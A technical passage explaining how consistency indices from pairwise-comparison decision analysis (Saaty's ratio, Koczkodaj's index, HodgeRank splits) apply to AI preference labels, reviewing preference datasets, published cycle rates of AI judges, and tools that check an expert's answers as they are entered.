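Koczkodaj and Szwarc argued for a stronger rule, that making one triad worse should never make the whole matrix more consistent. This would have favoured indices that score a matrix by its worst triad. Brunelli objected to the rule in *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015). Pant and colleagues describe the counterexample, a matrix of five items in which changing one comparison makes one triad worse but improves the other two triads that contain that comparison. In a matrix of n items, each comparison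 belongs to n − 2 triads, so a correction that helps most of them may well hurt one.

### Cycles that pass and rankings that fail

Siraj, Mikhailov and Keane (2012) report in *A heuristic method to rectify intransitive judgments in pairwise comparison matrices* that a relatively high percentage of the matrices that pass Saaty's test contain cycles. Siraj's thesis gives detailed figures from a simulation of this kind. For each number of items, Siraj generated 50,000 consistent matrices, added a random error to every comparison, and swapped some entries with their reciprocals to imitate a rater who writes a number in the wrong place.

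| Items | Matrices that pass Saaty's test | Share with a cycle, passing matrices | Share with a cycle, all matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32,937 | 0.6% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 26,751 | 7.8% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 23,535 | 25.0% | 45.2% |
| 6 | 20,351 | 44.9% | 61.1% |
| 7 | 16,817 | 64.4% | 74.0% |
| 8 | 14,794 | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| 9 | 12,388 | 88.6% | 88.6% |

With three items, passing the test is good evidence that there is no cycle, but with nine it is no evidence, because cycles are as common among the matrices that pass as among all matrices.

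The exact percentages depend on the size and type of the simulated errors. When Siraj instead picked every entry at random from Saaty's scale of 1 to 9, fewer than 1 percent of the passing five-item matrices had a cycle. Random entries on that scale are mostly large, and matrices with large ratios rarely pass unless the ratios happen to be consistent with one another. Matrices with small ratios pass easily. On a scale whose highest ratio was only 1.5, 99.9 percent of random five-item matrices passed.

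Many hidden cycles must therefore run through weak preferences. If a rater puts A at 1.1 times B when B is really 1.1 times A, the direction is wrong but the ratio is off by a factor of only 1.21. A cycle caused by such an error may do little harm if the developer uses the preference strengths, but it does more harm if the developer discards them, because every label then counts equally in training.

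Some hidden cycles are more serious. Mikhailov and Siraj's *Improving the Ordinal Inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices* gives an example with five items. The stated ratios range from 4/3 to 5/2, and the consistency ratio is 0.083, so the matrix passes. Yet four of its ten triads are circular, and the maximum possible is five. The coefficient of consistence is only 0.2, well below the average of 0.5 for random labels. Any ranking must contradict at least two of the comparisons, and the ranking from Saaty's own method contradicts four. Koczkodaj's index flags this matrix because the ratios around its worst cycle multiply to 4.4, which gives an index of 0.78.

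Koczkodaj's index, however, also rejects many sets of comparisons that contain no cycle. In an example from Bozóki and colleagues, an expert filled in half of a matrix comparing five items. The answers give a clear order: item 1 beats 3, 3 beats 2, 2 beats 5, and 5 beats 4. Even if the expert fills in the rest as consistently as possible, the index cannot fall below 0.62.

The strengths explain why. The ratios along this chain are 1.5, 2, 4 and 3, which multiply to 36, but the expert put item 1 at only twice item 4, a discrepancy of a factor of 18. The five comparisons form a loop, and filling in the missing comparisons divides it into three triads. Spreading the discrepancy equally gives each triad T = 18^(1/3) = 2.62, and so an index of 0.62. Even if the expert had put item 1 at 9 times item 4, the highest rating on Saaty's scale, a factor of 4 would remain and the index would be 0.37.

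A result in *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties*, by Rutka and Smarzewski (2026), suggests how often rankings fail. They consider three items and draw the entries for the first over the second, the second over the third, and the first over the third at random between 0 and 1. The probability that Koczkodaj's index is at most ε is then

ε + ((1 − ε)/2) × ln(1 − ε).

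At the limit of 1/3, the probability that a triad passes is 0.198, so about 80 percent of these triads fail even though none of them can be circular. Entries below 1 always rank the third item above the second and both above the first.

### Coding each win as a number

To apply Saaty's test to better-or-worse labels, a developer has to invent a ratio α, because the matrix needs a ratio for each win. The developer then enters α for every win and 1/α for every loss.

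If A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, the first two labels imply that A is α² times C, but the third entry is α, so T = α. A perfect ranking is therefore inconsistent whenever α is above 1. If C beats A instead, the third entry is 1/α, and T = α³. The table shows both indices for three responses. The acceptance limit is 0.052 or 0.058 for Saaty's index, depending on which average for random matrices is used, and 0.33 for Koczkodaj's.

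| Ratio for each win (α) | Saaty's index, ranking | Saaty's index, cycle | Koczkodaj's index, ranking | Koczkodaj's index, cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.28 | 3.56 | 0.89 | 0.999 |

The labels are the same in every row, so the differences in the results come from α, which no rater supplied. At α = 2, Saaty's test correctly passes the ranking and fails the cycle. At α = 9, it also fails the ranking, with a consistency ratio of about 0.5. At α = 1.3, it passes both. The ranking begins to fail when α reaches 2.63 or 2.76, and the cycle begins to fail at about 1.4. Koczkodaj's test separates the two only if α is between 1.14 and 1.5.

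Always using α = 2 detects a cycle in a small set of responses but can miss it in a larger one. It works for three responses, and for the running example with four, where A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D. The consistency ratio in that example is about 0.14, against 0.045 for a perfect ranking of four responses. But adding a fifth response that loses to all the others lowers the ratio to 0.08, and the cycle goes undetected. With nine responses of which only the top three form a cycle, the ratio is 0.048, barely above the 0.044 for a perfect ranking. Averaging dilutes the cycle, as it does the single error in Koczkodaj and Szwarc's example.

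Another possible repair is to recalculate the random average, since Saaty's comes from matrices with entries between 1/9 and 9. For three responses with random labels, three quarters of the matrices are rankings and a quarter are cycles. At α = 2 their average index is 0.083. Dividing by this average gives a perfect ranking a ratio of 0.32, so it now fails the 10 percent rule, and it would keep failing for every α up to about 116. The rule relies on a good expert being able to get close to zero, but binary labels never can, because they cannot record that A leads C by more than it leads B.

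Koczkodaj's index is simpler for binary labels. Each triad is either a ranking or a cycle, so for any number of responses the index is 1 − 1/α³ if there is at least one circular triad and 1 − 1/α if there is none. The index shows only whether a cycle exists, which the win counts already show without an invented ratio. The limits for expert matrices do not apply to binary labels, and a developer who has only such labels can count cycles instead without losing information.

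### Feedback with real strengths

Some feedback does record strength of preference. The eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work has four degrees of preference in each direction. But "much better" is not a ratio, so the developer has to choose a number for each of the four degrees, where binary labels need only one. The scale also has a top, so if A is much better than B and B is much better than C, the rater has no stronger label for A over C. A developer who codes the top label as 9 will find these honest answers inconsistent. Siraj points out the same problem in Saaty's scale, where an expert who rates A at five times B and B at three times C cannot enter 15 for A over C.

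A language model used as a judge can supply finer strengths, because it computes a probability for each possible verdict, which can be converted to odds. Suppose a judge gives A a 73 percent chance of being better than B, and B the same chance of being better than C. Each comparison has odds of 2.7, which implies odds of 7.3 for A over C, or a probability of 88 percent. If the judge gives 80 percent instead, the odds are 4 and T is 1.8. These three comparisons would pass Saaty's test and fail Koczkodaj's.

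A very confident judge can fail both tests even when its verdicts form a ranking. If a judge gives 99 percent to all three verdicts, the first two imply a probability of 99.99 percent for A over C. The gap is less than one percentage point, but the odds are 99 where the rule requires 9,801, so T is 99 and the triad fails both tests by a wide margin. Before applying either index to a judge's probabilities, a developer should check whether the judge is right 99 percent of the time when it reports 99 percent, and perhaps cap the most extreme probabilities.

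Repeated votes on the same pair also give odds. If 70 of 100 voters prefer A, the odds are 70 to 30, or about 2.3. If all of only three voters prefer A, the odds are infinite, so small samples need some adjustment. Even where the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, chance will make the observed odds slightly inconsistent, so an index above zero is not by itself evidence of bad raters. The developer needs to know how large an index sampling error alone would produce.

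### Separating scores from cycles

Besides computing a single index, a developer with graded data can separate the part of the comparisons that scores can explain from the part that they can't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication rule into addition, so the log-odds of A over B and of B over C should add up to those of A over C. The ranking method HodgeRank finds the scores whose differences fit the observed log-odds with the smallest sum of squared errors. The errors left after this fit make up the cyclic remainder.

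Çarboğa, Koczkodaj and Yaylı (2026) set out this split for complete matrices in *Recursive Multilevel Decomposition of Pairwise Comparison Matrices*. Each response's score is the average of its row of log-odds, counting the comparison with itself as zero. Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves the remainder. Each response's entries in the remainder add up to zero, so a response that gains against some others loses the same total amount to the rest. The two parts are orthogonal, so the sum of the squared log-odds over the whole matrix equals the sum of the squared score differences plus the sum of the squared remainder entries.

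For the comparisons with ratios of 2 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 4 for A over C, the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to ln(6/4) = 0.41. The split assigns a third of this to each comparison as the remainder. The score part corresponds to ratios of 1.75, 2.62 and 4.58, and the third is the product of the first two. All three judgments change a little because nothing in them shows which one was wrong.

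In the running example, suppose a judge gives odds of 2 for every win. A, B and C each get a score of 0.17 and D gets −0.52. These scores reproduce all three of D's losses exactly and leave the whole cycle in the remainder. The remainder therefore distinguishes the cycle from indifference among A, B and C, which would give the same scores.

Çarboğa and colleagues prove that the sum of the squared values of ln T over all triads is n/2 times the sum of the squared entries of the remainder matrix. The size of the remainder therefore combines the contradictions in all the triads, whereas Koczkodaj's index depends only on the largest ln T, which comes from the most contradictory triad.

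This identity also shows what the split does with binary labels. With the same α for every win, ln T is ln α in a ranked triad and 3 ln α in a circular one. If there are c circular triads, the remainder's share of the total squared log-odds is

(n − 2)/(3n) + 16c/(n²(n − 1)).

For a given number of responses, the share depends only on the number of circular triads and not on α, so it contains the same information as the coefficient of consistence. For four responses, it is 1/6 for a perfect ranking, 1/2 for the running example and 5/6 for two circular triads. It is not the share of bad labels. Even for a perfect ranking, it approaches one third as the number of responses grows, because consistent ratios would compound along the ranking, while binary labels give every win the same ratio.

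For complete matrices, this share equals an index that Barzilai proposed in 1998, one of those that Brunelli and Fedrizzi tested. They prove that it does not change when every entry is raised to the same power, which is why α does not matter. They also prove that it fails the continuity requirement. If a judge gives odds of 1.01 around a cycle of three, the scores explain nothing and the share is 1, the worst possible value. If the judge calls all three pairs equal, the share is 0. A developer should therefore look at the size of the remainder as well as its share, because by share alone a few near-ties could seem as contradictory as a cycle of confident verdicts.

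HodgeRank can also handle missing comparisons, in which case it splits the remainder into two parts. One part consists of cycles around triads with all three comparisons, and the other of cycles around longer loops that complete triads do not fill. The second part includes the cycle of four responses that a count of circular triads misses when nobody has compared A with C or B with D. If the developer has compared each response with only one other, the comparisons form no loop, and the remainder is zero however wrong the labels are.

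## Which datasets can show a cycle, and how many have been found

Every index described so far needs comparisons that form a loop, but most public preference datasets contain no loops within a prompt. Where loops exist, the labels usually come from ratings or rankings, which can't form a cycle. Most published cycle rates therefore come from experiments in which researchers had an AI judge make new comparisons of existing responses.

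### What a dataset needs before it can contain a cycle

Suppose a rater has compared m pairs among n responses, and the comparisons connect all the responses, directly or through others. Connecting them without a loop takes n − 1 comparisons. Each further comparison joins two responses that already have a path between them, so it closes one new loop. The number of independent loops is therefore

m − n + 1.

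If the comparisons fall into several unconnected groups, the number of groups replaces the 1.

A prompt with a single pair has 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 independent loops. Four responses split into two separate pairs have 2 − 4 + 2 = 0. If the rater compares all six pairs, the four responses have 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. They contain four triads, but the log-odds summed around any three determine the sum around the fourth. Comparing one response with each of the others gives no loops, however many responses there are.

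A developer with a budget for 60 labels could compare one pair of responses on each of 60 prompts and get no loops. Comparing every pair among four responses would cover only 10 prompts but give 30 loops. Checking labels against one another therefore means labelling fewer prompts, so a developer may prefer to do it only on a sample.

Even where there are loops, a cycle is possible only if the rater judged the pairs separately. If the rater scores each response and a program labels the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner, the labels always follow the scores and can't form a cycle. Labels from a single ranking of all the responses can't either. A rater who picked the scores or the ranking at random would therefore pass every test for cycles.

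This assumes the program compares one number per response. Zhang and colleagues could build cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback because it rates each response on several criteria.

### The main public datasets

The table applies both conditions to some widely used datasets. It counts the loops within a single prompt.

| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Where the labels come from | Independent loops | Can the labels form a cycle? |
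|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 2 | people choose one of two | 0 | no |
| HelpSteer2 (Nvidia) | 2 | people rate each response | 0 | no |
| HelpSteer3 preferences (Nvidia) | 2 | people compare two | 0 | no |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 2 | users vote between two models | 0 | only between models |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | one accepted response, three rejected | 0 | no |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | GPT-4 rates each response | 3 | no |
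| Nectar | 7 | GPT-4 ranks the responses | 15 | no |
| MT-Bench human judgments | 6 | people compare pairs | up to 10 | yes |
| Summarize from Feedback | varies | people compare pairs | varies | yes |

Nectar's labels cannot form a cycle because they are derived from rankings. It is the easiest dataset to misread, because its 21 labels per prompt look like the complete set of paired comparisons for which Kendall and Babington Smith designed their coefficient. That coefficient would be 1 on every prompt, regardless of how consistent GPT-4's judgment was. InstructGPT's labels have the same limitation, because its raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time.

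RewardBench 2 is a test set for reward models. Its labels rank one response above each of the other three but don't rank those three against each other, so they can't form a cycle. A judge who compares all six pairs of the same responses can still produce one. A dataset whose labels can't contain a cycle may therefore still be useful for testing whether a judge produces cycles.

Arena data has few votes per prompt but many per pair of models, about 200 on average in the data that Sun and colleagues cite. But the votes come from different people asking different questions, so a cycle between models wouldn't show that any single rater had contradicted themselves.

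A developer who uses ratings can miss preferences that direct comparisons would show. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both kinds of feedback on the same responses. The language model Alpaca-7B wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated each response from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of responses. Its ratings and comparisons agreed on only 42 percent of 42,000 pairs. Those of human raters agreed on 41 percent of 500 pairs.

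Much of this disagreement comes from ties, where one method gives a winner and the other calls the responses equal. Even when both methods picked a winner, they picked different ones in 38 percent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's pairs and 34 percent of the human pairs. Some of the human disagreement may be between different people, but both sets of GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels came from the same model. No consistency index could detect the model's inconsistency from labels based on its ratings.

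### Cycle rates of AI judges

The simplest experiment uses three responses to each prompt. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took responses from AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for testing chat models. They chose groups of three models by how far apart the models were in quality. They had the judge compare every pair twice in each order and averaged the probabilities it gave. The table shows the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences were not transitive.

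| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| A well ahead of B, B close to C | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| A close to B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| A close to B, B close to C | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Coin tosses would give 25 percent, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than guessing. Its rate also barely changed with the gaps in quality, as one would expect if it couldn't detect them. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not tell the responses apart and relied on its biases. Averaging over both orders largely cancels any preference for the response shown first, so very small differences in probability may have decided many of these verdicts.

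GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate rose from 4 to 8.5 percent when all three models were close in quality. Developers often build training data by sampling all the responses to a prompt from one model, and the higher rate is probably a better guide for such data.

Xu and colleagues also used the judge's probabilities to measure contradictions in the strength of its preferences. For each pair, they compared the judge's probability with the one that the other two pairs imply under the Bradley-Terry model. Their measure, which is zero when there is no contradiction, ranged from 0.112 to 0.143 for GPT-4-Turbo and from 0.259 to 0.265 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo had the same 4.0 percent rate on two groups, but its measure was 0.112 when both gaps were large and 0.122 when A and B were close.

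When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models, though a few appeared when they showed it each pair only once, in a random order. The ranking still depended on which model served as the common opponent. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0 to 96.4 percent.

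More recent judges have low cycle rates on sets of four responses. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had several models compare all six pairs of responses to each prompt in RewardBench 2. GPT-5.2 produced at least one cycle on 5.0 percent of prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 8.2 percent. If no pair ties, a prompt with a cycle has one or two circular triads out of four, so GPT-5.2's rate corresponds to 1.25 to 2.5 percent of triads. That is below every figure for GPT-4-Turbo, although GPT-4-Turbo judged different responses.

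*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested two Llama 3 models as judges of responses from UltraFeedback. The 8-billion-parameter model violated transitivity in 10.8 percent of samples, and the 70-billion-parameter model in 7.6 percent. When the judges considered only how well the responses followed instructions, the rates fell to 8.5 and 6.0 percent, perhaps because a narrower question leaves a judge less room to change its standard from one pair to the next. The paper also names HelpSteer2 as a source of data but gives rates only for UltraFeedback. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, so it can't supply a triad without a third response from elsewhere.

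Liu, Guo and colleagues tested ten models as judges on groups of five items. When the models judged summaries of news articles and answered directly, the share of groups containing a cycle ranged from 3.8 percent for Phi-3-medium to 17.5 percent for GPT-3.5.

Asking the judge to reason before answering made these rates worse. Liu, Guo and colleagues tested ten models on three tasks, and transitivity fell in 29 of the 30 combinations and did not change in the other, though they describe a decline only in "some cases". For GPT-3.5 on summaries, the share of groups with a cycle rose from 17.5 to 36.7 percent. The researchers suggest that each piece of reasoning may bring in a slightly different standard of judgment.

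The highest figures come from Yu and colleagues. Their 68 percent for Qwen2.5-Max is an average over five sets of AlpacaEval questions, with rates ranging from 64 to 75 percent. On the same measure, the rate was 82 percent for the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, 70 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, and 57 percent for Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a judge.

### Why these rates are not comparable

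The studies compare different numbers of responses and count different things. The table shows each result next to the rate expected if coin tosses decided every preference, with no ties.

| Judge | Responses compared | What the percentage counts | Result | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | prompts | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | prompts | 20.9–22.9% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | prompts | 5.0% | 62.5% |
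| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | prompts | 8.2% | 62.5% |
| Ten models, on summaries | 5 | groups of five | 3.8–17.5% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 7 | responses | 68% | 96% |

The Llama 3 results are missing because their chance level depends on the denominator. Tripathi and colleagues count a violation when A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. Coin tosses would give 25 percent if the denominator includes every triad, and 50 percent if it includes only the triads in which A beats B and B beats C. The definition also appears to count a tie between A and C as a violation, although such a triad is not a cycle.

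The share of prompts with a cycle can be several times higher just because each prompt has more responses. A judge that gets each label wrong 1.7 percent of the time, independently of the others, would produce a cycle on 1.7 percent of prompts with three responses, 5.0 percent with four and 23 percent with seven.

Yu and colleagues' measure is also very sensitive to verdicts that change with the order of presentation, which it counts as ties. If a judge ranks seven responses perfectly except for one such verdict, between the second-ranked and sixth-ranked responses, the measure is 71 percent, slightly above Qwen2.5-Max's average.

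A judge that always picks the first response it sees may produce many cycles or none, depending on how the researcher handles presentation order. If every pair follows the order of a fixed list, earlier responses always beat later ones, and the labels form a perfect ranking. If the order is random, so are the labels, and about a quarter of the triads are circular. If the researcher shows both orders and records conflicting verdicts as ties, every pair is a tie and there are no cycles. A published cycle rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method the researchers used.

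Ties also limit how many cycles a judge can show. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' main comparison of judges, about 92 percent of pairs had a winner. If the ties fell at random, 78 percent of triads would have a winner in all three pairs and could form a cycle. In Bansal and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5-Turbo called 47 percent of pairs equal, counting those where its verdict changed with the order of the responses. By the same calculation, only 15 percent of its triads could form a cycle. Real ties fall mostly on responses of similar quality, where cycles are most likely, so they probably hide more cycles than these calculations suggest.

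### Human labels

Summarize from Feedback, in which people compared pairs of summaries, is one of the few datasets whose original human labels can form cycles. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that 98.4 percent of its five-item groups contained no cycles. None of the ten AI judges reached that rate on summaries, but the rates can't be compared fairly. The AI judges' rates come from a different dataset, and the human dataset has only about 6.3 comparisons per prompt, fewer than the ten needed to compare every pair among five items.

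The same paper simulates careless raters by reversing 10 percent of the human labels at random, which lowered the share of groups without a cycle to 87.6 percent. If every pair had a label and the original labels were perfectly transitive, the same reversals would leave only 55 percent of the groups without a cycle. The missing comparisons therefore hid roughly three quarters of the cycles that the errors would have caused. Data this sparse can score close to 98 percent and still contain many mistakes.

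The 98.4 percent figure also doesn't measure how often one person contradicts themselves, because the labels on a prompt may come from several people. To measure that, a researcher would have to ask the same person to compare every pair among at least three responses. Public datasets more often have several people judge one pair. The human labels for AlpacaEval, for example, cover about 650 questions with two responses each, and four people judged each pair. These labels show how often people disagree with one another, but they can't contain a cycle because each question has only two responses.

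### Consistent judges can be wrong

In one task, Liu, Guo and colleagues asked ten models to put events from a story in order. Phi-3-mini had the fewest cycles, with 97.2 percent of its five-item groups transitive, but it also agreed least often with the human labels, at 60.2 percent. On summaries, Mistral-7B had the second-highest transitivity, at 95.1 percent, but agreed with people on only 63.6 percent of pairs.

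Across the ten models, the published figures for direct answers give a correlation between transitivity and agreement with people of 0.53 for summaries and −0.11 for the order of events. Giving the same verdict when the two items swap places correlates more strongly with agreement, at 0.88 and 0.40. Ten models are too few for precise estimates, but swapping the order looks like the more informative test. It also needs only two responses per prompt, so a developer can run it on datasets that have no loops.

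Transitivity was more closely related to stability. Liu, Guo and colleagues sampled ten reasoned answers to the same question from each model, and the more transitive models repeated their verdicts more often. The three models that Pokharel and colleagues tested did not follow this pattern.

A change that makes a judge more accurate can also produce more cycles, so choosing a judging method by its cycle count can mean choosing the less accurate one. When Llama-2-13B generated reasoning before judging summaries, its agreement with people rose from 58.3 to 66.6 percent, but its transitivity fell from 86.6 to 55.8 percent.

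Liu, Zhang and colleagues found the same conflict between the instructions they gave to one judge, Qwen3-32B.

| Instructions | Prompts with a cycle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five detailed criteria, prefer a clear winner | 6.7% | 85.7% |
| Short, prefer a clear winner | 6.3% | 84.2% |
| Four criteria, tie only in exceptional cases | 5.7% | 82.0% |
| The same four criteria, tie whenever in doubt | 2.3% | 76.8% |

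The last two rows are close to a controlled experiment, because the instructions differ mainly in their guidance on ties. Telling the judge to declare a tie whenever it had any doubt cut the cycle rate by more than half. The judge did not necessarily get better at telling good responses from bad, since this measure leaves ties out and a judge can reduce its cycles by declaring more ties.

The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about ties. It says in one place that accuracy excludes them, but its procedure counts them as errors. It seems more likely that ties were counted as errors, since a judge that answers only when it is confident should be right more often on the answers it gives. In that case, much of the loss in accuracy is also due to ties.

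These figures also give an estimate of how many errors cycles can reveal. If errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, a cycle rate of 6.7 percent with four responses would imply that about 2.3 percent of labels were wrong. With the same instructions, the judge failed to pick the correct response in 14.3 percent of comparisons, so random errors of this kind would account for only about a sixth of its failures. The true share is probably higher, because errors between similar responses cause fewer cycles and some failures may be ties. Even so, the gap suggests that many of the judge's errors are systematic.

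A preference for longer responses is the standard example of a systematic error that causes no cycles. It acts like extra points added to each response's score, as does any bias that depends only on the individual response. A preference for the first response shown can cause cycles because it depends on the order in which the researcher presents each pair.

Tripathi and colleagues measured how strongly such biases affect AI judges. They recorded which answer a judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, then had another model make the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. Across four open models, judges comparing the answers directly switched to the rewritten one in about 35 percent of cases. When they scored each answer separately, the preference changed in only about 9 percent. Some rewritten answers may have been better, but 35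 percent is far above any of the cycle rates for the Llama 3 judges. If a judge has the same bias on every pair, these errors will not appear as cycles.

The bias is not universal. Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference in average length between the responses that GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred and those it rejected. A developer has to test for each bias directly, for example by changing a response's style while keeping its content the same.

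Too few cycles can also be a warning. Tripathi and colleagues gave judges pairs of responses that followed every formatting instruction equally well, and told them to consider nothing else. The judges declared a tie in only 2.4 to 7.3 percent of cases. A judge that must pick a winner in each pairing of three equally good responses, and so chooses at random, should produce a cycle about a quarter of the time. A rate near zero on such responses would mean that the judge was ranking them by something other than the quality it was asked to assess.

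## Checking labels as they are given

The measures in the earlier sections apply to finished sets of comparisons. By the time an analyst finds a contradiction in a finished set, the rater may have forgotten the items or left the project. Decision analysts have therefore developed programs that check each answer as an expert enters it, while the expert can still explain what they meant.

These programs compare each new answer with what the earlier answers imply. A simpler version of this check works for better-or-worse labels. Deciding what to do about a conflict is harder, because the mistake is often in an earlier answer rather than the new one.

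### The best possible completion

The usual formulas can't be applied to an incomplete matrix because they need every entry. After each answer, Bozóki and colleagues' program instead treats the missing comparisons as unknowns and looks for the values that would make the whole matrix as consistent as possible. If even this completed matrix is too inconsistent, the answers already given must contain a problem.

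Write y_ij for the logarithm of the entry that compares item i with item j. In a consistent triad, y_ij + y_jk − y_ik is zero. The program fixes y_ij for every comparison the expert has answered and chooses the rest to

minimise z, subject to −z ≤ y_ij + y_jk − y_ik ≤ z for every triad.

At the solution, z is the size of the contradiction in the worst triad, and Koczkodaj's index is 1 − exp(−z). Because the unknowns appear only in sums and differences, this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly and exactly. Seven items form 35 triads, which give 70 inequalities. In tests with three to nine items, the calculation took less than 0.05 seconds on an ordinary computer.

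The program raises an alarm if the index exceeds a limit, which Bozóki and colleagues set at 1/3. It then identifies the triads with the largest contradictions, and the expert decides what to change. Bozóki and colleagues left out automatic corrections because they think a program should support experts without making comparisons for them.

Each new answer fixes one of the unknowns, so the index can rise or stay the same but never fall. Once the index passes the limit, there is no point in continuing until the expert has reconsidered the answers so far.

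In one example with seven items, the expert compares item 1 with all the others, then item 2 with the remaining items, and so on. In the sixteenth comparison, the expert means to rate item 4 at 4 times item 5 but types 1/4.

| Answers so far | Latest comparisons | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | item 1 with items 2 to 7 | 0 |
| 9 | item 2 with items 3, 4 and 5 | 0 |
| 10 | item 2 with item 6 | 1/10 |
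| 11 | item 2 with item 7 | 1/4 |
| 15 | item 3 with items 4 to 7 | 1/4 |
| 16 | item 4 with item 5 (typing error) | 15/16 |

The expert had already rated item 1 at 1.5 times item 4 and at 6 times item 5, so item 4 should be 4 times item 5. The typed value is wrong by a factor of 16, which raises the index to 1 − 1/16 = 15/16. Typing the intended 4 would have left the index at 1/4.

The answers about items 2 and 3 also imply a value of 4, so three triads tie for worst. They share only one answer, the comparison of item 4 with item 5, so that answer is the most likely to be wrong.

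This error is easy to locate because it came late. Suppose the expert had instead made a mistake in the third answer, which compares item 1 with item 4, by typing 2/3 rather than 3/2. The index would have stayed at zero through the sixth answer, because the first six answers form no loop. The alarm would have come at the eighth answer, which compares item 2 with item 4 and is correct. The worst contradiction would then be in a single triad, and any of its three answers could be the wrong one.

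### Why the limit depends on which pairs have answers

A limit designed for finished matrices is too lenient for unfinished ones, because the best completion spreads a loop's disagreement over several triads. If the ratios around a loop disagree by a factor of 3.2, Koczkodaj's index is 0.69 for a loop of three items, 0.44 for four and 0.32 for five. The last value is within the limit of 1/3.

Saaty's consistency ratio has the same problem, but analysts can correct it by also leaving gaps in the random matrices used for comparison. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) did this for different numbers of items and missing answers, filling the gaps in each random matrix to make it as consistent as possible. Csató and Bozóki (2026), in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*, reproduce the results. For four items, the average index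 of random matrices is 0.884 with no answers missing, 0.583 with one missing and 0.306 with two. With m answers missing among n items, it is approximately the average for complete matrices multiplied by

1 − 2m/((n − 1)(n − 2)).

This factor is the share of independent loops that remain. A complete set of answers for n items has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent loops, and each missing answer removes one, as long as the items stay connected.

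*Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (Ágoston and Csató, 2026) shows that the limit depends on which comparisons are missing as well as how many. If an expert has answered four of the six comparisons among four items, the answers may form a loop of four, or a triad with the fourth item attached by a single comparison. The average index for random answers is 0.265 for the loop and 0.317 for the triad. No choice of missing values can reduce the contradiction in a complete triad, but in a loop of four, the values chosen for the two missing comparisons can partly reduce it.

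In one example, an expert rates A at 2 times B, B at 4 times C, C at 2 times D, and A at 5 times D, although the first three answers imply that A is 16 times D. Filling in the two missing answers as consistently as possible gives a consistency index of 0.0284. Dividing this by the average index for random complete matrices gives a ratio of 0.03, which looks excellent against Saaty's limit of 0.1. Adjusting the average for the number of missing answers raises the ratio to 0.093, which still passes. Adjusting it for which two answers are missing as well raises the ratio to 0.107, which fails.

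How many answers are missing usually matters much more than which ones. For the loop of four, the refined limit changes the result for 1,156 of the 83,521 possible sets of answers, or 1.4 percent. Which answers are missing matters more when there are few loops. With five items and five answers, the average index is 0.172 if the answers form one loop of five, and up to 0.226 if the loop is shorter.

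Csató and Bozóki show how a better limit can flag a questionable answer during an interview. In their example, a person compares six summer houses, and the seventh answer rates house 2 at 7 times house 4. Saaty's ratio jumps at this answer if it allows for missing answers, but otherwise stays below 0.1 throughout. Csató and Bozóki conclude that the seventh answer is worth reconsidering.

The alarm was useful, but it flagged the seventh answer, and the finished matrix suggests that the fifth was the problem. The seventh answer rated house 2 at 7 times house 4. The earlier answers implied a ratio of 31.5, which the person could not have entered because the scale stops at 9. In the finished matrix, the comparisons through each of the other four houses give ratios of 3.5, 5, 6 and 15, so 7 is reasonable. The fifth answer rated house 5 at 3 times house 6, while the comparisons through the other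 houses put that ratio between 0.4 and 1.

### Tolerances for implied answers

Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, propose a check that compares an answer with the single value that earlier answers imply for it. They call an answer independent if earlier answers do not imply it. With n items there are n − 1 independent answers, which connect all the items without a loop. For every other comparison, the program finds the implied value by multiplying the independent answers along the chain that links the two items.

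The program accepts an answer a if the implied value lies between a(1 − t) and a(1 + t), where t is the tolerance. Suppose the expert has rated A at 2 times B and at 6 times C, which implies that B is 3 times C, but then enters 5 for B over C. With a tolerance of 20 percent, the implied value must lie between 4 and 6, so the program rejects the answer. The expert can then accept 3 or change one of the independent answers. For example, raising A over C from 6 to 8 makes the implied value 4, and the answer of 5 becomes acceptable.

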